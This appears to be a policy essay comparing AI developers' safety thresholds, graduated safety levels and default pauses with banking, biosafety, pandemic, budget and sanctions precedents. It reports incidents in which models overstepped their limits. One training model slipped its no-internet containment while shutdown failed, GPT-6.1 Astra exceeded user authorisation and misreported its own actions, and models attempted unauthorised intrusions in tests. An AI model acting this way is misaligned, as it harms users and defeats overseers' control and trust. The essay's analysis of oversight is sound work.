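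Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Its trade measures were only part of the reason, because chemical companies also developed substitutes and richer countries paid many of poorer countries' costs. AI has only some of the conditions that supported the treaty.

| Support condition | Montreal Protocol | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders need something that members control | Markets, CFCs and the goods that used them | Partly. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, but anyone can copy published weights |
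| Members can measure what they limit | Tonnes of each chemical | Computing power, roughly. Dangerous capability, poorly |
| Members can detect cheating | Customs records and air samples | Large data centres are visible, but not what runs in them |
| Substitutes exist | Yes, for most uses | Safeguards make some models usable, but nothing replaces a withheld capability |
| Enough members join at the start | The treaty required countries with two-thirds of world consumption | The United States and China would both have to join |
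| Latecomers get help | Extra time and a fund | No equivalent |

Air sampling helped expose violations of the Montreal Protocol even after every country had joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air sampling could not expose a secret AI training run in the same way, because training releases no distinctive gas.

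Chips are the most promising part of the comparison. If the main suppliers sold advanced chips only to developers that accepted a common rule, a company that stayed out would lose the means to compete. This would work less well against a company that already had enough chips or a country that could make its own.

### Penalties at the end of 2026

No law yet makes developers stop at a common capability threshold. Three laws do attach penalties to related duties.

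| Law | When penalties apply | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2026 for developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, and honouring a trigger would cost it $500 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that cost. The EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, which would deter a breach if the developer thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. The developer could also keep the model out of Europe and continue elsewhere.

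California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, which comes close to enforcing an if-then commitment. But the state can enforce a promise only while the framework contains it, and the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily break the law.

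### The calls to slow down together

In February, critics complained that Anthropic treated the lack of political will as a given while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did little to change it. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps on its own.

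The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, posted that Amodei was right. But ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model.

A developer's public support for a joint slowdown doesn't show whether it would stop if the others did, as in an assurance game, or keep going to gain an advantage, as in a prisoner's dilemma, because it has reason to call for a slowdown in either case. Evaluators inside each company would help more, because they could tell the other companies whether it had stopped. Coordinating without a government also carries a legal risk, since competition authorities may object when rivals agree to hold back their products.

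The American government declined to act as the enforcer. Axios reported in mid-September that President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, arguing that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord he and six companies signed that day is voluntary.

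The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks, but neither step commits them to limit what their developers build. A chip agreement modeled on the Montreal Protocol would depend heavily on Washington, because American companies design most of the advanced chips and American export rules already restrict who can buy them.

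## Graduated responses and AI safety levels

A developer that cannot make its rivals stop is more likely to keep a promise that requires little sacrifice. This is one reason to replace a single threshold that halts everything with steps that grow stricter as the danger grows. The school, for example, could give its players extra water breaks at 29°C, shorten practice at 32°C and move indoors at 35°C.

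The cost-loss rule shows the problem with a single-step response. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100. Close monitoring of a model costs 0.1 and would prevent half of them. A pause costs another 5 and would prevent the rest.

| Response | Worth its cost when the chance of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and a pause together, as a single step | 5.1% |
| Monitoring, as a first step | 0.2% |
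| The pause, as a second step | 10% |

If the developer can only pause or do nothing, it does nothing at a 3% chance, even though monitoring would be well worth doing, and pauses at 7%, even though monitoring alone would be better.

Early steps also give people experience in responding. Coaches who have shortened a few sessions already know how to gather the players and rearrange the afternoon. The last step is smaller too, because a team already down to half an hour of practice loses less by going indoors.

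Steps work only if someone can measure the range between the extremes. With a thermometer that showed only "safe" or "dangerous", the nurse wouldn't know when to order water breaks. Each step also needs a defined response, since a rule to "take more care at 32°C" leaves the coach to decide what that means. Finally, the school needs a rule for easing restrictions, such as reopening the pitch after an hour below 33°C. Without one, the coach will resist every step as if it were permanent.

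### Prompt corrective action for American banks

The fullest precedent is a 1991 American law that requires supervisors to treat a bank more strictly as its capital falls. Capital, roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

Supervisors previously chose how to respond to troubled banks, and they preferred to work with them informally. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the shortage. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used their strongest powers, though this may partly reflect which banks supervisors chose to treat that way. GAO called for a "tripwire system" requiring firm action against specific unsafe practices. Congress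 made firm action compulsory that December, but tied it mainly to capital levels.

The law sorts banks into five categories. The current ratios come from OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the rule for nationally chartered banks.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
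| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

The ratios in the first three columns divide increasingly narrow definitions of capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which safer assets count for less. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by unweighted total assets. A bank must pass every test to be in either of the top two categories.

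FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from the agency that insures American deposits, lists the duties in each category.

- A well capitalised bank may not make a payment to its owners that would leave it undercapitalised.
- An adequately capitalised bank also faces limits on deposits it obtains through brokers.
- An undercapitalised bank must stop paying dividends and, within 45 days, submit a plan to restore its capital. It may not grow except as the law allows, and needs permission to open branches, buy other companies or enter new lines of business.
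- A significantly undercapitalised bank may not raise its senior executives' pay without approval. Supervisors must also take at least one further measure, such as making it sell new shares, shrink or replace its managers.
- A critically undercapitalised bank needs permission for any major transaction outside its usual business. Supervisors must generally close it within 90 days.

Closure usually means receivership. The FDIC takes control, tries to sell the bank's business to a healthy bank, and ensures that insured depositors get their money. Shareholders normally lose everything. Supervisors can use another remedy only if the bank's main regulator and the FDIC agree to it and record why it would serve the law's purpose better.

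Duties accumulate from one category to the next, so a critically undercapitalised bank also has all the duties of the two categories above it. Any company that controls an undercapitalised bank must guarantee that the bank will carry out its plan. A bank leaves a category by raising its capital, but the guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, for four quarters in a row.

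Supervisors may also treat a bank as one category lower if it has poor management, bad loans or other unsafe conditions. They must first give notice and offer a hearing, and they cannot use this power to put a bank in the lowest category. The bank can ask them to reconsider if its circumstances change, but the restrictions normally stay in place until they answer.

### Bank failures after 2007

The financial crisis was the law's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

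| Position in September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved, mostly through mergers, with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and off both lists | 30 |

All 270 failures caused losses to the deposit insurance fund, which the law was supposed to protect. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without ever entering the three lowest categories, and their median loss was 29.1%. GAO estimated that, after allowing for the banks' condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the steps, but this difference could be due to chance.

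The main weakness was the use of capital as the indicator, because capital falls late, after loans have already gone bad. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets, all at full risk weight, and $105 million in capital, a ratio of 10.5%. Builders who borrowed $150 million from it stop making payments. Until the bank records a loss on those loans, its ratio stays at 10.5%. If it then records a $50 million loss in one quarter, its capital drops to $55 million and its ratio to 5.8%. The bank goes from well capitalised to significantly undercapitalised, skipping the categories in between.

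Many real banks skipped steps too. Of the 270 that failed after entering the process, 40% first entered below the undercapitalised level, including 14% that entered at the lowest level. Nearly half of the failures came after two quarters or less of undercapitalisation, which left little time for a 45-day plan to work.

Other indicators gave earlier warning. Before most of the failures, the banks that would fail had more overdue loans than healthy banks, fewer assets they could sell quickly, and more of their lending in a single sector. Supervisors had put 82.5% of the failed banks in one sample on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the median bank on the list had been there for 631 days.

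But early indicators, such as a place on a watch list, didn't oblige anyone to act, and the compulsory steps depended on an indicator that came late. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action beyond the compulsory steps until their last 180 days.

The law worked better than the failures suggest. Banks often hold extra capital to stay out of the lower categories, and a bank that survived for this reason doesn't appear among the 569. Supervisors also told GAO that the 90-day limit helped state officials close banks despite political pressure, and gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank and bid more for it. The banking regulators' inspectors general also found that supervisors had applied the steps appropriately, but that the reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn had limited the results (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

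GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the system and only one wanted to abolish it without a replacement. An earlier trigger would catch more troubled banks but also restrict some healthy ones, which is easier to accept if the first restrictions are mild. Regulators have since raised the tier 1 requirements and added the common equity test, but the new test still measures capital.

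### Biosafety levels

Anthropic modeled its numbered safety levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle microbes, and the resemblance can mislead. American guidelines, first published in 1984, describe four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and staff can work with them on an open bench. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 covers microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so the laboratory also controls the direction of its airflow. At level 4, which includes the Ebola virus, staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

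A laboratory chooses the biosafety level before work starts, according to the microbe and what the staff plan to do with it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American guidance allowed routine diagnostic work at level 2 but called for level 3 to grow the virus. The levels classify work by hazard, and laboratories at all four can operate at the same time for decades.

Biosafety levels are therefore not a graduated response in the way the bank categories are. Salmonella doesn't turn into Ebola, so the guidelines don't have to specify how quickly a level 2 laboratory must be upgraded to level 4, or what work it may do in the meantime. An AI developer needs those rules because its next model may belong at a higher level than its building and staff are ready for.

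Level 4 was also easier to describe in the guidelines, because the viruses existed and laboratories had already handled them. Anthropic had to describe safeguards for models that nobody had built.

### The 2009 pandemic phases

The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2009 plan for influenza had six escalating phases. In the first three, a virus circulated mainly among animals and caused at most scattered human cases or small clusters. Phase 4 meant the virus was spreading from person to person well enough to cause outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 required such outbreaks in two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 required them in a second region too.

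A new H1N1 virus, commonly called swine flu, tested the plan within weeks. WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April 2009, phase 5 two days later and phase 6, the highest, on 11 June, when it described the pandemic's severity as moderate. The phases measured only how far the virus had spread, so a mild virus could reach phase 6 just as a deadly one could. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, which committed them to large purchases before they knew how dangerous the virus was.

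In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also separated the global phase from national action and told countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments. This let a country respond mildly to a mild virus, but people could no longer tell in advance from a global announcement what a particular government would do.

An AI scale based on task length could repeat WHO's mistake, because task length is only a rough proxy for danger. A middle step may also leave little time to act. WHO's pandemic alert stayed at phase 4 for two days, which was too short for a government to carry out the measures designed for that phase.

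### The history of AI safety levels

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the leading chatbots of the time. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It left ASL-4 and beyond "largely undefined", but promised to define each level by the time its models reached the one below.

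The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how the company took this structure apart.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A level now refers to a set of safeguards instead of a class of models. The autonomy threshold becomes a "checkpoint" | The abilities it had first chosen did not justify ASL-3 safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next level in advance | Capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels |
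| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Attackers are more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through stolen weights |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops setting out escalating levels for future models | Lists of controls for future levels are "overly rigid" |

Each change has a reasonable explanation, and the first probably improved the policy. Once a level meant a set of safeguards, Anthropic could apply stricter safeguards to a model when the public used it than when trusted users did, which is closer to how biosafety levels work.

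The March 2025 change did more damage because it withdrew the promise to define the next level in advance, which had kept the rules ahead of the models. Anthropic made this change less than two months before it activated ASL-3. By then it had described in general terms which capabilities would require more than ASL-3, but it had not published the detailed warning tests it had promised in 2023. It changed the insider rule eight days before the activation. Both changes came late enough to raise the suspicion that the company was fitting the rule to the model.

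Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem in 2026. It could have written easy requirements for levels 4 and 5, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy. It instead described what a developer should be able to prove at each threshold. For example, a developer whose models could help an amateur make a known biological weapon should argue convincingly that neither customers nor people who steal the model will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This approach leaves room for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but outsiders can check whether a developer has installed a particular safeguard more easily than they can judge whether its argument is strong.

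Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy was meant to specify safeguards two levels beyond current models, while the new one specifies them only for the next level. They regret this change less than might be expected, because Anthropic never properly defined its level 4 standards and its new roadmap has concrete near-term goals. One of those goals is a "regulatory ladder" of policies for governments to adopt as risks increase, so Anthropic still sees value in graduated rules, at least for governments.

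### OpenAI's reduction to two levels

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk. OpenAI could release a model if it was rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it if it was rated High or below. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to High and Critical, and said that each corresponds to specific commitments.

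OpenAI lost less than it might appear from the numbers, because moving a model from Low to Medium had not restricted its release. Medium was much like a place on a bank supervisor's watch list. It had some value as a public warning that a model was closer to the level at which OpenAI would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI could have kept Medium and attached a modest duty to it, such as more frequent tests or a published plan for the High safeguards.

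Both companies have ended up with few formal steps and a large gap between them.

| | Steps with a defined response | Way back down |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Five categories | Raise capital, with a guarantee that lasts for four good quarters |
| WHO phases, 2009 | Six phases, with recommended actions | Later periods for falling and ended waves |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Two levels in detail, with more to follow | New evidence that the model is below the threshold |
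| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Separate thresholds for each kind of risk, with no numbered levels ahead | No general procedure |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | High and Critical | New evidence or a reassessment |

Easing restrictions is harder for AI than for banks. A bank can raise more capital, but a model that can help design a weapon today will still be able to do so next year. Its developer could relax the safeguards if better tests showed that the first finding was wrong. Anthropic left itself this option in 2025, when it called the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 provisional. A developer could also relax safeguards if outside defences improved. For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws matters less once companies have fixed the flaws it can find. A framework could list both as grounds for relaxing safeguards, and keep the safeguards in place during the review, as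 bank supervisors do with their restrictions.

### Room for more steps

In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research, with milder safeguards. The company used to have two such steps. One was the 2024 checkpoint, which led to more tests and faster preparation instead of stricter safeguards. The other was the lower research threshold, which it dropped in February 2026.

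The banking record suggests using rough early indicators for the first steps of a graduated response and saving the best evidence for the last. If every step used the same kind of evidence, evaluators who can't tell whether a model has crossed one threshold would do no better with four. In biology, a high score on a written test could require the developer to start a laboratory trial and filter dangerous questions. Written tests raise many false alarms, but a false alarm at this step would lead only to the trial and the filter. If the trial couldn't rule out substantial help to novices, the developer would restrict the relevant abilities to vetted users. Only strong evidence of such help would block the model's release entirely.

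The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem. Steps have to be far enough apart that new models don't routinely skip one, and Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 2.4 times its predecessor's. Suppose, as before, that the danger point is 40-hour software tasks, and that a developer sets its first step at two-hour tasks and each later step 2.4 times higher. If time horizons double every four months, models reach a new step about every five months.

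| Step | Task length | Months after the first step | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 0 | Test every month and publish the results |
| 2 | 4.8 hours | 5 | Start work on the full safeguards |
| 3 | 11.5 hours | 10 | Limit the model's access to sensitive systems |
| 4 | 27.6 hours | 15 | Continue only with the full safeguards in place |
| Danger point | 40 hours | 17 | |

If the developer again needs nine months to respond, work that starts at step 2 will be done by month 14, just before step 4, but work that starts at step 3 won't be done until month 19, after models have become dangerous. Reaching an early step therefore has to trigger preparations for a later one. If each step triggered only its own safeguards, most of them would be ready only after models had reached the next step.

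In this example, if capability doubles every 89 days, safeguards that the developer starts at step 2 will be ready only at about the time models reach the danger point. Adding a fifth or sixth step wouldn't help, because the steps would be closer together and models could more easily skip one. To leave more time, the developer would have to start the safeguards earlier or build them faster.

A few more steps could be defined now, perhaps only one or two below each existing threshold. They would suit AI research and cyberattacks best, because testers can measure those skills on tasks of increasing length or difficulty. For biological weapons, the middle steps would have to be based on the kind of evidence available, because there is no scale of danger to divide into steps. The federal proposal for AI hazard levels would face the same limits.

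The duties should also be cumulative, as they are for banks. A model that jumps from below step 1 to step 3 would then have to meet the requirements of all three steps, and the developer would have to stop and complete any preparations it had missed.

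## Defaults that bind when a threshold is crossed

A developer that must stop until it has finished its preparations works under a default stop. Once the threshold is crossed, work halts until someone approves a restart. Under a default continue, work goes on until someone objects. Suppose the head is stuck in a meeting when the temperature at the school's pitch reaches 35°C. The pupils stay indoors if the rule closes the pitch until the head reopens it, but they keep running outside if the pitch stays open until the head closes it.

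Whether the default is to continue or to stop matters only when nobody decides, but that may happen often when tests are disputed. Suppose evaluators review 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. They judge 70% of each kind correctly and can't agree on the rest before the planned release date. Releasing the undecided models by default would let out 3 dangerous ones, while holding them by default would let out none but delay 27 safe ones.

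One company can use both defaults at once. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a release needs the approval of the chief executive or a delegate, so if neither acts, the model is not released. The Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release by doing nothing, because the framework specifies that it cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without it. The board may reverse leadership's decision, but if the board does nothing, the release goes ahead.

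### The American deficit law of 1985

In the mid-1980s the American government was borrowing more than $200 billion a year, and Congress couldn't agree on what to cut. In December 1985 it passed the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors. The law set deficit targets that fell to zero by 1991. If Congress and the president missed a target by more than a small margin, automatic cuts would make up the difference. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, with Social Security pensions and several anti-poverty programmes exempt. The sponsors hoped the cuts would be unpleasant enough to force a deal.

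The White House and congressional budget offices forecast the deficit. The Comptroller General, who ran Congress's audit office, used their forecasts to calculate the cuts, and the president had to order those cuts without changing them.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | | $150 billion |
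| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | Zero | $64 billion | $269 billion |

In July 1986, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role. The Court held that because Congress could remove him from office, he could not tell the president how to carry out the law. The law's fallback then applied, and cuts would happen only if Congress voted for them and the president signed. The targets and the formula stayed the same, but if Congress did nothing, the cuts would no longer take effect. Congress did vote to confirm the $11.7 billion in cuts that had already taken effect that year.

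In 1987 Congress made the cuts automatic again by letting the White House budget office decide whether they were due. That office worked for the president, who would have to deal with the effects of any cuts. Congress also loosened the targets and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget until 1993.

The decision rested on a forecast at the start of the fiscal year, and nobody was penalized if the actual deficit was larger. In October 1989 the budget office forecast a deficit of about $116 billion, which meant cuts of about $16 billion, but the deficit reached $221 billion. A recession and the rescue of failed savings banks explain part of the error, but everyone involved had a reason to welcome a low forecast. Congress also moved a military payday a few days earlier, which shifted the expense into the previous fiscal year, when the forecast no longer mattered.

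By 1990 the next round of cuts would have removed about $85 billion, roughly a third of the spending they covered. Congress and President George H. W. Bush instead negotiated a new budget and replaced the fixed deficit targets. The new law capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required legislators to offset the cost of new tax cuts or benefits. Legislators control those decisions directly, whereas a recession can raise the deficit whatever they do. Congress mostly kept to the new limits until the budget went into surplus in 1998.

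### UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a default that Iran could not change. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed on Iran. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could veto any new ones.

The negotiators solved this by changing the question the Council would vote on. If a party to the deal notified the Council of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned. Vetoing that resolution would therefore let the sanctions return rather than block them.

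The United States tried to use this "snapback" in 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a party, and the attempt failed. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain, which were still parties, gave notice. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, three weeks before the power to restore them expired.

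This default took effect mainly because Iran, the country it would hurt, had no vote on the Council. Congress and the president could escape their own default by passing an ordinary law. The size of the response also mattered. The sanctions on Iran were a fixed list the Council had already approved, but the American cuts grew with every missed target until nobody was willing to carry them out.

The snapback also had weaknesses. It didn't start automatically, and the Europeans waited until 2025 to trigger it, six years after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. Russia and China rejected the returned sanctions as invalid, so the default did more to settle the Council's rules than to determine whether governments would follow them.

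### OpenAI's response to Astra

The fullest test of a written default in AI came in the summer of 2026, with OpenAI's model Astra. A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Work that met the controls continued. The company also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

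Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that it was moving safety and alignment work first. It restarted its large training run for future versions of the model on 28 August.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, it built an attack that escaped from a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

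OpenAI began the release two days after the confirmation and reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. A ChatGPT user may be able to approve a flagged action, but a task run through OpenAI's developer API stops.

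| Date | What OpenAI did | What its framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| 1 September | Confirmed Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | An updated framework before any model reached Critical |
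| 3 September | Began the release with restricted cyber functions | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

The first step matched the framework. The clearest departure is the missing update, which OpenAI still had not made by early December, though it had written only that it "expected" to make one. The framework's detailed security requirements cover models at High, and *Path to Astra* describes many safeguards but doesn't set a Critical standard to compare them with. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI had met the condition for lifting a halt, and the company didn't need anyone else's approval to decide that it had.

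On a strict reading, the halt never applied. Astra was only possibly Critical until 1 September, when OpenAI announced both that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. A developer that controls the date of the finding can finish its safeguards first and never have to stop. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the finding to avoid the halt, and it had disclosed its suspicion early. But if the rule had required a halt once OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical, it would have applied from 7 August, including to the smaller training runs that OpenAI continued.

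OpenAI also judged whether its own safeguards were sufficient. In its tests of attempts to get past the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with other filters as backup. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with tempting security systems within reach. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

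A British government test suggested otherwise. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The Next Web's account adds that the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Both results could be right, because a model may avoid one kind of misbehaviour and still engage in another. Still, an outsider deciding whether to lift a halt might have wanted more evidence.

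By November, a Critical finding no longer led to a visible stop. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and 588 of them were previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical flaws to the people who maintain Linux, along with proposed fixes. The framework's table lists a different response from restricted access, though restricting access may be sensible because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do.

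### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

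After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman connected the pause with a commitment to intervene when capabilities outpace the company's ability to keep models safe. That commitment is general and has no stated threshold, so executives had to decide when it applied. In August, Anthropic reported that it had made a similar choice, halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy no longer contained a general duty to pause.

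An incident on 20 September led to the longest list of stopped activities. A research model in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a gap in the filtering of web addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. Training resumed on 1 October after eleven days, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. During the pause, the company used AI to attack its own defences and found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors. It now trains its leading models in an "offline world" of stored web pages.

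The default stop also worked badly in this incident. OpenAI's August monitoring rules give staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the highest priority is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In September the alert came after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed. A developer should test its shutdown mechanism as often as it tests the model, because a written default to stop is of little use if the mechanism doesn't work.

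Incidents may be easier triggers than capability thresholds because they leave less to argue about. In the chatbot case, nobody had to decide whether the model had "meaningfully" reached the chatbot. The cause also made it clearer what to repair, and therefore when to restart. But incident triggers take effect only after a failure, and the first serious failure of a more capable model could be impossible to repair.

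OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and so before customers could suffer harm. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, but announced on 28 September that the model had fallen short of its release standards. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company had made the model more persistent with difficult tasks and, according to Mint, had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

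Here a default stop held. GPT-6.1 Astra needed a pass and didn't get one, so OpenAI kept it inside the company, even though Anthropic launched a new model the same day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for use in later versions. In mid-November OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. However, OpenAI based the decision on the model's behaviour, judged against an unpublished standard, and not on a capability threshold. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will accept a commercially costly delay, but not that crossing one of its capability thresholds would lead to one.

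OpenAI's newer safety reviews extend the same kind of default to earlier stages by keeping a model in research until it passes review. In September, OpenAI went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

### The dispute over rigid defaults

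Karnofsky objects to a harsh default, such as a compulsory pause, because it puts pressure on whoever must decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and commits the company to a response that may turn out to be wrong.

The deficit law supports the first objection, because officials relied more on optimistic forecasts and accounting tricks as the cuts became more painful. Astra gives some support to the second. A complete halt in August would also have stopped the alignment training and safety tests, which OpenAI considered urgent enough to move to its new systems first. Someone writing the rule in 2025 could easily have failed to foresee this.

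The precedents suggest that a commitment can constrain the body that made it, even if that body can revise it, when revising it is hard. Congress had to pass a law in public to escape its targets, and the 1986 cuts took effect in the meantime. Anthropic had to publish a new policy and answer for it. OpenAI didn't need to revise anything in September, because its own judgement was enough to satisfy the existing text. Critics of Anthropic's dropped pause say that a company which can revise a commitment at will has made no commitment, and they are right that a rule the company's own judgement can satisfy binds very little when it conflicts with what the company wants.

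One way to answer both sides would be to have someone outside the company decide whether a threshold has been crossed. An outsider would not lose revenue from a pause, so a harsh default would put much less pressure on the decision. The outsider would also set the date of the crossing, so a developer could not delay the finding until its safeguards were ready. But the response could still be the wrong one, and the company could still rewrite the rule or dismiss the outsider. OpenAI's four outside assessors don't fill this role, since they examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

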